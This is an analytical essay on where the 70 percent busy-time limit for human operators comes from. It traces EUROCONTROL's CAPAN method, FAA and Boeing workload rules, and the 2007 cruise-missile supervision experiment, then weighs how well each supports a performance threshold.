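According to Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*, a set of slides for a 2025 workshop, the other 18 minutes, or 30 percent of the hour, cover recuperation and work that no particular event triggers, such as general monitoring of the radar screen. A controller at CAPAN's limit may therefore have very little free time. If watching the screen takes 15 of the 18 minutes, the controller is occupied for 57 minutes of the hour, or 95 percent.

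A drone designer who counts monitoring as work and limits the operator to 70 percent busy time is applying a much stricter rule than EUROCONTROL does. Leaving monitoring out is closer to EUROCONTROL's practice, but the designer then has to assume that watching drones takes about as much time as watching aircraft.

Russo writes that EUROCONTROL settled on 70 percent by fine-tuning the simulation's event logic during the first CAPAN studies. It ran these studies together with several real-time simulations, in which live controllers handle simulated traffic. Flynn and colleagues similarly write that real-time simulations and an operational trial validated the bands. Neither source gives the results or explains how many controllers took part and how the experimenters recognized overload. It's quite possible that the controllers made more errors above the limit, but the published explanation includes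 no evidence of this.

This tuning ties the percentage to a particular list of tasks. Suppose a certain flow of traffic overloads the controllers in a real-time simulation, and the computer program adds up 42 minutes of tasks for that flow. If the analysts had made every task one seventh longer, the program would have added up 48 minutes, and the limit would be 80 percent instead of 70 for the same controllers and traffic.

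EUROCONTROL also changes the task list. Russo describes it as fully customizable, and at least two working controllers from every unit help the analysts adapt it to local procedures. This probably makes the task times more realistic, but each change could in principle shift the percentage at which controllers become overloaded, while the limit stays at 70.

Crutchfield and Rosenberg ran a small independent check on calculated busy time. They simulated arrivals at Chicago's O'Hare airport, with a computer model in place of the controller, and had two former controllers watch the traffic on a display. Every four minutes, each rated how heavy a real controller's workload would be, on a scale from 1 to 10. The share of time the simulated controller spent on tasks accounted for 45 percent of the variance in the ratings. The number of aircraft alone accounted for 69 percent, and the number of activities,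 weighted by urgency, accounted for 77 percent.

In the busiest condition, the simulated controller spent an average of 79 percent of the time on tasks, well inside CAPAN's overload band, but the average workload rating was only 5.25 out of 10. One person gave all the ratings for that condition, without hearing any radio traffic, so they are weak evidence of a real controller's workload. They do fit the suspicion that 70 percent means overload only when used with CAPAN's own task list.

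### One limit, two capacities

Planners who agree on the limit and the task list can still disagree about how many aircraft to allow. Flynn and colleagues compared capacity estimates for 14 sectors under the Maastricht control centre, based on traffic from one day in July 2001. For one sector, EBMALUX, the 70 percent limit gave a capacity of 36 flights an hour by one method and 49 by another.

The lower figure comes from the peak method. Analysts find the hour when the controller has the most work, then add or remove flights until the work in that hour takes 42 minutes. The resulting number of flights in that hour is the capacity.

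The higher figure comes from a regression over the whole day, which fits a curve to the workload in each period against the number of flights that entered the sector. The figure is the number of flights at which the curve crosses 70 percent.

The results differ because the same number of flights can require very different amounts of work. In another of the Maastricht sectors, workloads between 50 and 55 percent occurred with 29 to 51 flights. A regression gives easy and difficult periods equal weight, but the hour with the most work generally also has the most complicated traffic.

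In the EBMALUX peak hour, 36 flights required 42 minutes of work, an average of 70 seconds each. At that rate, 49 flights would require 57 minutes and keep the controller busy for 95 percent of the hour. (The true figure would probably be higher, because conflicts multiply as traffic gets denser.) In this sector, using the regression instead of the peak method is therefore about as permissive as raising the limit from 70 to 95 percent.

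The two methods differed most for EBMALUX. They agreed exactly in one of the other sectors and differed by one to seven flights in the remaining twelve. Flynn and colleagues thought the regression usually overestimated capacity, and they tried two more pessimistic versions that used only the more difficult periods. These gave 42 and 39 flights for EBMALUX.

Some of the capacities in force were below the level set by the 70 percent limit, and others were above it. One sector had a declared capacity of 33 flights an hour when the peak method gave 42, and another had a declared capacity of 50 when the method gave 45.

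### Sixty, seventy and ninety percent

In June 2025, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, held a workshop on airspace capacity at which several participants asked why the limits differ so much. Their questions and the written replies are in ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025). One participant wrote that Brazil and Saudi Arabia use 60 percent and the FAA uses 90, and asked how EUROCONTROL had determined its 70, but received no written answer. The 60 percent figure comes only from participants' questions.

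Vern Payne, who answered for the FAA, said the 90 percent came from a statistical analysis of the types of operation, combined with the sophistication of the automation. American systems do much of the work of coordinating flight plans and changing radio frequencies, so controllers can spend more of their time keeping aircraft apart. Payne said the FAA, Brazil and Saudi Arabia consider different elements in their methods, mainly because their levels of automation differ.

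If this is right, the three limits may all describe a controller who is close to fully occupied. Planners in one place would leave 40 percent of the hour for work they don't count, and planners elsewhere would leave 30 or 10 percent.

The model of Welch and colleagues makes it possible to see whether differences in counting could be large enough. It separates four kinds of work:

- *transition tasks*, such as accepting a flight and making first contact
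- *conflicts* between aircraft
- *recurring tasks*, such as scanning the traffic and checking that flights follow their clearances
- *background tasks*, such as setting up displays and reading weather forecasts

One can use their values for a typical American sector with 16 aircraft to calculate the controller's busy time, then repeat the calculation, leaving out one kind of work after another.

| Work that the analyst counts | Busy time with 16 aircraft |
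|---|---|
| Transition, conflict, recurring and background tasks | 79% |
| Transition, conflict and recurring tasks | 69% |
| Transition and conflict tasks | 58% |
| Transition tasks only | 20% |

The controller and the traffic are the same in every row, but planners could put the controller's limit at roughly 80, 70 or 60 percent depending on what they count. The close match with real limits is partly luck, since Welch and colleagues chose several of the values to fit observed traffic. Still, differences in counting are clearly big enough to produce this spread.

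RECEP's allowance for scanning gives a similar result. At 1.25 seconds per aircraft per minute, a controller with ten aircraft on the screen spends 21 percent of the time looking at them. If CAPAN's analysts counted this time, their limit would be 91 percent, almost the same as the FAA's. But Payne attributed the FAA's 90 percent to automation and did not say that it includes scanning. It's also unclear whether CAPAN counts thinking, or listening to a pilot repeat an instruction. A participant asked about this and received no written answer.

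The FAA uses a rule to warn managers when a sector is getting too full. Welch, Cho and colleagues (2013) analysed this rule in *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction*. It covers only the work of handing flights from one sector to the next, and a sector is full when this work takes up 100 percent of the time. This seems at first to contradict the explanation that planners who count fewer tasks have to leave more time in reserve, which implies that this limit should be the lowest of all.

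The rule allows 36 seconds of work per flight, so if flights spend six minutes in a sector, it can hold ten of them at once. Payne said the 36 seconds came from observers who sat behind controllers and timed them with stopwatches. In their 2013 paper, Welch and colleagues fitted a fuller model to American traffic data, counting conflicts, recurring tasks and background tasks separately. The best-fitting handover time was only 14 seconds, so the 36 seconds probably include a good deal of other work.

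Planners can therefore leave out some tasks and still set a high limit, as long as they allow more time for the remaining tasks. However, a fixed allowance per flight suits some sectors better than others. Welch and colleagues found that the warning rule is accurate for most sectors but tends to overestimate the capacity of small sectors, where conflicts take up much of controllers' time, and of large sectors, where recurring tasks take up much of it.

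The explanation holds up reasonably well, though task times matter as much as the list of tasks. A direct test would be to assess the same sector with an American method and with CAPAN, then compare how many flights each allows. One participant asked whether anyone had done this, and again there is no written answer.

Differences in counting can't account for all of the variation, however. Robertson and colleagues used the same task list and task times throughout their Chicago study, but the load that controllers called very heavy ranged from 125 percent in one sector to 205 percent in another. They attributed some of this range to the controllers' judgment and could not fully explain the rest.

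## What did process control and military engineering standards add?

Later papers on drone supervision cite William Rouse's book *Systems Engineering Models of Human-Machine Interaction* (1980), as well as Schmidt's queueing study, for the 70 percent figure. Aircraft designers had been using limits of 70 to 80 percent for pilots since about 1969. If researchers had independently found that plant operators, pilots and air traffic controllers all falter at about the same load, the figure would deserve a good deal of trust.

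### Rouse's two servers

A NATO study group described part of Rouse's book in its catalogue, *A Directory of Human Performance Models for System Design* (McMillan, Beevis and colleagues, 1991). Rouse used queueing theory to work out how a system might shift tasks between a person and a computer as the load changes. The models have two servers, one human and one automatic. The study group thought they were highly situation-specific and more useful late in a design than early.

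A simple version of such a model could produce a figure of 70 percent. Suppose requests bring 54 minutes of work an hour, which would keep a person working alone busy 90 percent of the time. If the computer takes over two in nine requests, the person is busy for 42 minutes, or 70 percent of the time. Under the simple wait formula, the mean wait for the person falls from 9 service times to 2.3. If the computer takes three in nine, the person is busy 60 percent of the time and the mean wait is 1.5 service times. A designer could reasonably choose either arrangement, and neither choice would be evidence that people work worse above 70 percent.

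It is unconfirmed whether Rouse's 70 percent comes from a queue like this, from measurements of plant operators or from a rule of thumb for designers. These would be very different kinds of support. Until someone traces the number to an experiment that had a specific task and counted errors or delays, the citation shows only that later authors associate the figure with Rouse.

### Adding up a pilot's seconds

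Timeline analysis is simpler than queueing theory. Designers list what a pilot has to do and when, estimate how long each task takes, and divide the flight into short windows. For each window they calculate

$$\text{workload} = \frac{\text{time required}}{\text{time available}} \times 100$$

The result can exceed 100 percent, so it is an offered load rather than a utilization.

Boeing was using the method by 1959. Boeing engineers Donald Parks and George Boucek explain it in a chapter of *Applications of Human Performance Models to System Design* (McMillan, Beevis and colleagues, 1989). Analysts start from a typical flight that includes the worst conditions they expect. They work out which displays and controls the pilot needs at each point, then take task times from published data, mock-ups and simulators.

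Suppose that in one ten-second stretch of an approach, a pilot has to read the altitude, set a new radio frequency and answer a controller:

| Task | Total time | Eyes | Right hand | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the altitude | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | – | – |
| Set the radio frequency | 4.0 s | 4.0 s | 4.0 s | – |
| Answer the controller | 2.5 s | – | – | 2.5 s |
| Sum | 8.0 s | 5.5 s | 4.0 s | 2.5 s |
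| Share of ten seconds | 80% | 55% | 40% | 25% |

In the example, the workload is 80 percent if the pilot does one thing at a time. But most pilots can talk while turning a knob, so Parks and Boucek calculate workload separately for eyes, hands, feet, hearing, speech and thought. The busiest of these channels is at 55 percent. The analyst can also move a task to a less busy time. If the altitude reading can wait, the one-at-a-time workload drops to 65 percent.

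Thinking is the hardest part to time. In an early flight-test programme, pilots would look at a display, pause and then act. The pause was a nearly constant share of the task time, so Boeing's analysts added that share to their estimates. A later version of the method calculates thinking time from the number of readings or settings a device can have. A device with $n$ possibilities carries $b = \log_2 n$ bits of information, and the thinking time in seconds is

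$$0.272 + 0.125\,b \quad (b < 8) \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.272 + 0.230\,b \quad (b > 8)$$

A five-position switch carries 2.3 bits and adds 0.56 seconds. The formula also gives very different times for nearly identical gauges. A gauge with 255 possible readings adds 1.27 seconds of thought, and one with 257 adds 2.11. No pilot would notice the difference between the gauges, but the extra 0.84 seconds is 8 percent of a ten-second window, which is nearly the whole gap between a 70 percent limit and an 80 percent limit.

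### Seventy to eighty percent of ten seconds

McMillan and colleagues report that analysts usually set the limit at 70 to 80 percent. They regard 85 percent as marginal and expect a pilot at that level to drop some less important tasks to get back to about 80 percent. In the example, a half-second glance at a warning light would make the window marginal.

The same directory gives the usual window length as seven to ten seconds. A much longer window would hide short peaks, and a very short one could only give 0 or 100 percent, because at any instant a pilot is either busy or not.

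The short window makes the pilots' limit much stricter than a 70 percent cap on a drone mission. An operator who alternates 42 seconds of work with 18 seconds of rest stays at 70 percent over any five minutes, but when measured over a moving ten-second window, the load is above 80 percent for 36 seconds of every minute. An analyst using the pilots' limit would therefore want to redesign this job, even though a drone planner would accept it.

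### Where the pilots' limits came from

Parks and Boucek say they chose 80 percent because pilots had been seen to "start dropping tasks" at that level to keep up an acceptable pace. They suggest that pilots might spend the remaining time moving from one task to the next. They do not say how many pilots this involved, on which flights, or what the pilots dropped. They also let the analyst choose a different limit.

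The observation is plausible, and it is closer to a measured change in behaviour than anything in the queueing models. But a pilot who skips a routine check at 80 percent may be managing the load sensibly and performing the important tasks as well as before. To show a threshold in performance, the engineers would have had to report how well the pilots flew.

Boeing's analysts usually compared the same flight in an existing cockpit and a proposed one, because they trusted relative results more than absolute ones. If the pilot's workload is lower in every time window with the new cockpit, the new design is probably an improvement whether the limit should be 70, 80 or 90 percent.

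McMillan and colleagues cite two sources for the wider range of 70 to 80 percent: a 1969 conference paper by Jones and Wingert of Honeywell, and DOD-HDBK-763, a 1987 US Department of Defense handbook. Jones and Wingert related the workload on the timeline to the probability that the pilot would succeed. Such a relationship could reveal a threshold, but not if the probability declined steadily as workload rose.

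The 1987 handbook has had two successors. The first, the handbook MIL-HDBK-46855A, *Human Engineering Program Process and Procedures* (1999), offered contractors procedures and preferred practices, and DoD worded its advice on analysis as what they "should" do. DoD then replaced it with a military standard, MIL-STD-46855A, *Human Engineering Requirements for Military Systems, Equipment, and Facilities* (2011). Under the standard, a task analysis must cover, among other things, tasks that coincide and the workload they may cause.

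### Do the calculations predict performance?

A limit on calculated workload is useful only if the calculation tracks how well people perform. Parks and Boucek compared their predictions with flight tests of the Boeing 757 and 767 and reported more than 90 percent accuracy. This is good evidence that the method describes what pilots do and how long it takes. The comparison doesn't test the 80 percent limit, because a timeline can be accurate without showing the load at which pilots make mistakes.

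Boeing and Douglas Aircraft also compared the calculated workload with other measures, with mixed results. The time that pilots were due to spend talking correlated fairly well with their own ratings of workload, at 0.51 on one scale and 0.63 on the NASA-TLX. The time they were due to spend looking had almost no correlation with either (0.04 and −0.02). This is a problem for applying the method to drone supervisors, who do a great deal of looking. Pilots also responded to a secondary task more accurately when the timeline predicted more thinking, but they should have been less accurate if the thinking were overloading them.

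Other engineers have doubted the task times themselves. McMillan and colleagues mention two reports from the 1970s that timeline analysis can overestimate how long a sequence of tasks takes, contrary to Boeing's experience. They also point out that most timelines assume that tasks follow one fixed order and that people's working speed doesn't vary. Their directory includes seven models for predicting workload or dividing tasks between people and machines, only two of which had been validated in any way.

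The simulation of naval display and control systems in *Development of time and workload methodologies for Micro Saint models* did better. Its predictions accounted for 78 percent of the variance in performance across 24 prototypes, and for 76 percent of the variance in one group's average workload scores. But the predicted and actual workload scores did not rise at the same rate, so the model was better at ranking the prototypes than at predicting each one's workload score. A designer choosing between two displays needs only the ranking, but enforcing a limit of 70 or 80 percent requires accurate scores.

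### Time pressure and the amount of information

Critics of timeline analysis often object that it treats a second of hard thinking like a second of flipping switches. Hendy and colleagues took up this problem in *Combining time and intensity effects in assessing operator information-processing load* (1997), using a simulated air traffic control task to study the effects of time and of the amount of information people had to process.

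They proposed that both effects can be explained by one ratio, the time a person needs to process the information divided by the time allowed for the decision. Suppose a controller needs 6 seconds to settle a conflict and has 10, a ratio of 60 percent. If twice as much information takes twice as long to process, the controller needs 12 seconds and the ratio is 120 percent. Halving the time allowed to 5 seconds also gives 120 percent. In the model, the two changes put the same load on the controller, and this load determines how hard the work feels and how well the controller does it.

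Hendy and colleagues' model is the best theoretical support for measuring load in units of time, because it explains how difficulty can enter the calculation without a separate scale. But it divides the time a decision needs by the time available before its deadline, not by the length of the mission. A drone operator who gets one request an hour, needs 9 seconds to handle it and has 10 is under severe time pressure at that moment, but is busy for only 0.25 percent of the hour. Another operator could be busy 80 percent of the time with tasks that have no deadline and feel little pressure. So even if the model is right, it doesn't imply a limit on busy time over a whole mission.

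### Time against mental resources

Other engineers thought time alone was the wrong thing to measure. According to multiple-resource theory, people have partly separate capacities for seeing, hearing, thinking and responding, so two tasks interfere mainly when they draw on the same one. VACP, a model a contractor developed for US Army helicopter studies, therefore rates how heavily each task loads the operator's vision, hearing, thinking and movement, and adds up the ratings of all tasks under way at a given moment. A third model, W/INDEX, also adds a penalty for pairs of tasks that interfere.

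Sarno and Wickens tested both of these against Parks and Boucek's timeline method. According to Crutchfield and Rosenberg's summary, the models accounted for 56 to 84 percent of the variance in performance when people combined laboratory tracking, monitoring and decision tasks, but only 12 to 42 percent when people flew a helicopter simulation.

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, these numbers mean that someone using the calculated load to guess which of two randomly chosen moments had the worse performance would be right 77 to 87 percent of the time in the laboratory and 61 to 72 percent of the time in the helicopter. Random guessing would be right half the time. In the helicopter, the more realistic setting, a designer who enforced a strict limit would therefore reject quite a few workable moments and accept quite a few bad ones.

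Sarno and Wickens also added and removed model features to see which helped. Models predicted performance best when they represented several mental resources, but adding a penalty for interference did not improve the predictions. This is evidence against reducing an operator's load to a single percentage. An operator who spends 70 percent of the time reading maps has little visual capacity left for a new alert, but one who splits that time between maps and radio calls may have plenty. It is not evidence against measuring load by time, because the timeline method can track eyes, ears and hands separately.

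### Are these limits independent?

The American limits may well share some of their history. Boeing's engineers used timeline analysis and wrote the US Navy's guides to human engineering. *User's Guide for the Design Sections of MIL-H-46855* (English, 1980) drew much of its material from earlier work by English's Boeing colleague C. W. Geer, who had written the Navy's guides to analysis in 1976. Geer then wrote a *Human Engineering Procedures Guide* for the US Air Force in 1981, and DoD gave its 1987 handbook the same title. These links don't prove that the handbook took its 70 to 80 percent limit from Boeing's 80 percent, but they make it rash to treat the two as independent findings.

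Honeywell's figure may have had a separate origin, and EUROCONTROL tuned its own 70 percent in air traffic simulations. But these limits apply to different quantities. Boeing's covers about ten seconds of a pilot's tasks, while EUROCONTROL's covers an hour of a controller's tasks and excludes general monitoring. If both groups had found a real threshold in human performance, there is no obvious reason it should be nearly the same percentage under such different counting rules.

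The resemblance is easier to explain by engineering habit. Designers know that people need some slack and that task times are uncertain, so leaving a fifth to a third of the time free is a natural allowance. Such a figure might then spread among colleagues. In a later chapter, Rouse and William Cody reported that aerospace designers tend to get information from co-workers rather than printed sources, and to rely on what is already familiar. The limits are most likely conventions, some with a common source, so their similarity adds very little evidence for a break at 70 percent.

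## What did the 2007 missile-control experiment find?

The 70 percent figure entered drone research through an experiment on cruise missiles. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, had people supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight, and those with 16 did significantly worse. Because the experiment measured how well people did their work, while Schmidt's queueing study was about delays, later researchers cite it as evidence that performance drops once an operator is busy more than 70 percent of the time.

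The experiment is good evidence that 16 missiles were too many for one person, but much weaker evidence for a 70 percent limit on busy time. The experimenters set the number of missiles, not the busy time, and extra missiles make the job harder in several ways.

### Redirecting missiles in flight

The missile was the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk, which an operator can send to a new target after launch. It needs very little piloting. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) separates three levels of control: keeping a vehicle stable in the air, steering it along a route, and deciding what it should do. In the missile experiment, automation handled the first two levels and the operator handled only the third.

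When a new target appeared, the operator had to choose which missile to redirect to it. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a 2010 review for the US Army by Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, notes that participants worked under a time limit and often picked an adequate missile rather than the best one.

Operators also answered occasional messages in a chat window. The researchers used this secondary task to measure workload and situation awareness without stopping the simulation. An operator who is slow to answer probably has little attention to spare, and one who answers a question about the missiles wrongly has probably lost track of them.

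The experimenters varied the tempo as well as the number of missiles. New targets appeared every four minutes at the low tempo and every two minutes at the high one. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a chapter on military networks by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, charts the results for 41 people. Fourteen of them had 8 missiles, 13 had 12 and 14 had 16. The group sizes are the same at both tempos, so each person probably worked at both tempos but with only one number of missiles.

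The researchers counted operators as busy only while they were changing missiles' orders, not while they were waiting or monitoring, according to the US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft* (2010).

### Worse performance with 16 missiles

In their chapter, Cummings and colleagues report that both performance and situation awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12. The result was consistent across the two tempos. They show the drop in a chart without stating its size. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop, since it was statistically significant, but it could still be too small to matter to a commander.

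They also report that the total time people spent on tasks "reached saturation" with 16 missiles. This could mean that busy time had stopped rising. If it was about the same with 12 missiles as with 16, something other than busy time must explain why performance fell. "Saturation" could also mean that people with 16 missiles had no time left. In that case the experiment shows what happens when an operator is fully occupied, which nobody disputes, but does not show what happens at 70 percent.

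A third possibility is that people spent about 70 percent of their time making changes and needed the rest to watch the missiles and read messages. The figure would then be a limit on measurable work, much like EUROCONTROL's 42 minutes per hour, and would depend on how much monitoring the job required. The busy times measured with 8, 12 and 16 missiles would show which interpretation is right, but later accounts of the experiment repeat only the 70 percent figure.

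Cummings and colleagues present the result as illustrating the inverted-U curve, but the experiment shows at most the curve's falling side. An inverted U also bends gradually, so if it is the right description, there may be no threshold.

### Was busy time the cause?

Because the experimenters assigned people to different numbers of missiles, it's reasonable to conclude that the extra missiles caused the worse performance. But an operator with 16 missiles is likely to be busier than one with 8, and also has twice as many missiles to track, twice as many candidates to compare for each new target, and a more crowded map. Any of the last three could lower performance and situation awareness, even in someone with plenty of free time.

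The experiment's two tempos roughly separated the effect of busy time from other factors, because they changed how much work arrived while the number of missiles stayed the same. Halving the time between targets doubled the number of retargeting decisions. Performance dropped at 16 missiles at both tempos. If busy time were what mattered, it should have dropped with fewer missiles at the high tempo than at the low one.

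It's hard to get this pattern from a threshold at 70 percent. People with 12 missiles would have to stay below 70 percent even at the high tempo, and people with 16 would have to exceed it even at the low tempo. Suppose retargeting was the only work that counted:

- With 12 missiles and a target every 120 seconds, each target must take less than 84 seconds of work.
- With 16 missiles and a target every 240 seconds, each target must take more than 168 seconds.

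So going from 12 to 16 missiles would have to more than double the time per target. If people checked the missiles one by one, a third more missiles should take about a third more time, or at most 112 seconds per target. An operator with 16 missiles would then be busy only 47 percent of the time at the low tempo, well below the supposed threshold.

The people controlling 16 missiles would also have faced more than 168 seconds of work every 120 seconds at the high tempo, an offered load above 140 percent. Cummings and colleagues mention no large drop in their performance from the low tempo to the high, though one would expect it at that load.

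Some other kind of work could explain the gap if it grew with the number of missiles but not with the number of targets. Checking on each missile is the obvious candidate, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's account excludes monitoring from busy time. It's also possible that tempo shifted the limit but the groups were too small to show it. Still, the simplest explanation of the published pattern is that keeping track of 16 missiles was difficult in itself.

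In *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (2004), a *HAL Report* from the Humans and Automation Laboratory, Cummings describes what seems to be the same series of tests. Some participants fixated on the chat window and neglected the missiles, which hurt their mission performance and situation awareness. Operators who do this will control missiles badly even when they have enough time to control them well.

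How this affects the 70 percent figure depends on whether reading and answering messages counted as busy time. If it did, people absorbed in the chat would have had high busy times and poor results, so the two would have been correlated even if a heavy missile workload did no harm. If it did not, the figure understates how occupied people were. Someone who spent 70 percent of the time redirecting missiles and 20 percent on messages would have had only 10 percent left for monitoring.

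### Three loads cannot locate a break

Even if busy time was the cause, an experiment with three numbers of missiles could not put the break at 70 percent. Suppose, with invented figures, that people with 8, 12 and 16 missiles were busy 50, 60 and 80 percent of the time, and scored 100, 98 and 80 points. At least three quite different relationships fit those scores exactly:

| Busy time | Sharp break at 62% | Sharp break at 75% | Smooth curve, no break |
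|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (8 missiles) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 60% (12 missiles) | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| 70% (nobody tested) | 90 | 96 | 91 |
| 80% (16 missiles) | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The three columns differ at 70 percent, where the imaginary experiment has no data. The two tempos would give the real experiment more data points only if they changed busy time. If they did, the drop should have shifted with tempo.

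The small groups also make it hard to tell a sudden drop in performance from a steady decline. With 14 people in one group and 13 in the other, a real difference of half a standard deviation would reach statistical significance only about one time in four, so performance could have declined noticeably between 8 and 12 missiles without showing up in the results. The drop from 12 to 16 was large enough to detect, which suggests that the decline got steeper. But the change may have been gradual, and it could have happened anywhere between 12 and 16.

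The Defense Intelligence Agency credits the 70 percent figure to earlier work, namely Rouse's book and queueing theory, and says the missile researchers used utilization as their measure. If this is right, Cummings and Guerlain had the figure before they collected their data. Their results may well have been compatible with 70 percent, but they would also have been compatible with 65 or 75 percent if the busy times on either side of the drop in performance were far enough apart.

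### Seventeen aircraft

Cummings and Guerlain supported their result with a comparison to air traffic control. In a 2001 study by Galster and colleagues, controllers did worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. The study concerned "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots keep their own distance from other aircraft and the controller mainly supervises. Free flight is therefore closer to the missile task than ordinary air traffic control, where the controller constantly gives pilots instructions.

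Each experiment could only show a drop at the loads its designers had chosen to test. The decline began somewhere between 12 and 16 vehicles in the missile study and between 11 and 17 in the aircraft study. These results are consistent, but they would also be consistent if the missile limit were 12 or the aircraft limit 17.

Later descriptions make the missile and aircraft results look more alike than they are. Cummings and colleagues write in their chapter that performance declines beyond 16 aircraft, "as with the missiles", but just before that they report that performance had already declined at 16 missiles. Chen and colleagues describe 17 aircraft as the most that controllers could handle well, but controllers had trouble at 17.

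Another air traffic experiment, which the Defense Intelligence Agency also reviews, gave a different result. In 1996, Brookings and colleagues had eight US Air Force controllers handle simulated traffic near an airport. In one session, the number of aircraft changed from 6 to 12 to 18 while the mix of traffic stayed the same, and performance showed no clear trend. In another, the number stayed at 12 while the traffic became more complex, and performance fell. The controllers scored about 80 percent with 6 aircraft of ordinary complexity and nearly 100 percent with 12 simple ones. If complexity matters this much, it may be partly a coincidence that two studies both found trouble at around 16 vehicles.

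The comparison is between numbers of vehicles, so it supports a busy-time limit only if the operators were about equally busy. They may not have been, since a controller in free flight probably has few countable tasks and a lot of watching to do.

### The case for a general figure

Researchers have good reason to want a percentage that applies to every system, because counting vehicles gives inconsistent answers. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues reviewed experiments in which one operator controlled several vehicles, and put the capacity at up to 12 for the Tomahawks, 8 for munitions that search for their own targets, and 5 for drones attacking air defences. They doubted that these numbers could be meaningfully compared, because the experiments differed in what "control" meant and how much was automated.

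Busy time seems to avoid this problem. A drone that needs a lot of piloting takes up more of the operator's time than a missile that flies itself, so fewer drones produce the same percentage of busy time. The Defense Intelligence Agency also points out that the measure is simple and objective, and that a computer could use it to balance an operator's workload.

Lee and colleagues argue for a general threshold on the grounds that, by their account, it held up well in the missile experiment as the number of missiles, the tempo and the complexity of the scenarios varied. A result that holds across such changes deserves more trust than one from a single condition.

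But all the conditions involved the same missiles and the same kind of decision, so the experiment can't show that the 70 percent limit is general. That would take several different jobs in which performance falls at different numbers of vehicles but at the same percentage of busy time. For example, the case would be strong if missile operators faltered at 12 to 16 missiles and drone pilots at 4 to 6 drones, and both groups were busy about 70 percent of the time when it happened.

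Cummings and her co-authors themselves gave a reason to doubt a universal figure. In the chapter on military networks, they write that it is hard to predict when an operator will become overloaded because this depends on the task, the level of automation, the tempo, training and experience. They also call the missile results "somewhat narrowly scoped". Busy time may reflect some of these differences, since an experienced operator finishes tasks sooner and so is less busy with the same vehicles. But it may not reflect them all, because a novice and an expert who are both busy 70 percent of the time may differ a great deal in how well they understand the situation.

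### How the claim spread

Within four years, other authors had based both a rule about busy time and a limit on the number of vehicles on the experiment. A dash in this table means the work gives no such figure when it discusses the experiment or busy time.

| Work | Vehicles one person can control | The 70 percent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) | Up to 12 missiles | – |
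| Cummings and Mitchell (2008) | 1 to 12 air vehicles, in various simulations | Performance is significantly worse above it |
| Chen and colleagues (2010) | 16 missiles | – |
| Defense Intelligence Agency (2010) | 16 craft, if the task is simple | Performance begins to fall around it; in another passage, it is "optimal" |
| Lee and colleagues (2011) | – | A robust threshold |

Cummings and Mitchell's wording probably did the most to make 70 percent look like an established fact. They wrote that "several studies have demonstrated" the decline, and cited the missile experiment, Rouse, and Schmidt. Of the three, only the missile experiment is known to have measured how well people supervised vehicles. Schmidt's result was that tasks wait longer, and it is unclear what Rouse's figure is based on. Yet a reader would reasonably think that all three were experiments in which people made more mistakes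 or missed more targets above 70 percent.

The three works are also unlikely to be independent. If Cummings and Guerlain took 70 percent from the earlier literature and found their data compatible with it, citing all three counts the earlier figure twice.

Lee and colleagues likewise call the missile result "a similar result" to Schmidt's, although Schmidt's is about delays and the missile result is about how well people redirect missiles. They also count a 2010 drone-scheduling experiment, again by Cummings, as another example of the 70 percent effect.

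The Defense Intelligence Agency gives the 70 percent figure two different meanings. It first says that performance begins to fall around 70 percent, citing an earlier paper by Cummings and Mitchell, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2007). That paper's abstract describes a study of how decision aids affect people who supervise several drones, and mentions no busy-time threshold. Later, the agency credits Cummings with the conclusion that 70 percent utilization is optimal. This claim is much stronger, because it implies that keeping operators at 50 percent wastes their time and may even make them worse at the job. If performance only begins to fall around 70 percent, operators may do equally well at 40, 50 or 60 percent, and a designer has no reason to give them more work.

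### From 12 missiles to 16 spacecraft

The agency wanted to know how many uncrewed support craft one astronaut could manage on a long mission. It found no published experiments on piloting several spacecraft at once, so it used results from air traffic control and drones. It concluded that one person can control 16 craft if the person only chooses destinations, 7 if the piloting or mission is moderately complex, and 4 if the craft differ and the work is complex.

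The figure of 16 does come from the missile experiment. The agency compares the operator to a chess grandmaster who plays many games at once, walking from board to board, and asks how many games the grandmaster can play before having to study each position again on every visit. It answers 16, citing Cummings and Guerlain, and adds that earlier work on free flight is consistent with that number.

This reverses the result. Participants with 16 missiles had significantly worse situation awareness than those with 8 or 12, so in the agency's analogy they were already losing track of the boards. Chen and colleagues make a similar mistake when they describe 16 missiles as the most that people could control before performance declined. The loose wording in the chapter by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan may have encouraged this reading.

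The agency also writes that there is no evidence that people can keep a complete mental picture of more than about 16 objects. The missile experiment could not have provided such evidence, because 16 was the largest number tested. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues had put the limit at 12 missiles three years earlier. A mission planner using the agency's figure would therefore give each astronaut 16 craft, a third more than that limit and the same number at which the missile operators had trouble.

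## Did later experiments find a break at 70 percent?

Later experiments give no good evidence that performance breaks at 70 percent busy time. Most of them could not have found a break, because they compared too few levels of busy time or measured something else. Lee and colleagues came closest to a direct test and found that errors rose steadily with busy time.

### How much data a break requires

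Suppose operators score an average of 100 points when they are busy half the time, and 80 points when they are busy 90 percent of the time. The scores in between could follow at least three paths (all the figures are invented):

| Busy time | Steady decline | Smooth curve | Sharp break at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 60% | 95 | 101 | 100 |
| 70% | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| 80% | 85 | 91 | 90 |
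| 90% | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The smooth curve and the sharp break never differ by more than 2 points, so it takes a lot of data to tell them apart. Suppose the break is real, the experimenter tests a separate group at each load, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points. With 28 people per group, the experiment has an 80 percent chance of showing that the decline isn't steady. To show a break rather than a curve, it needs about 310 people per group, or more than 1,500 in all.

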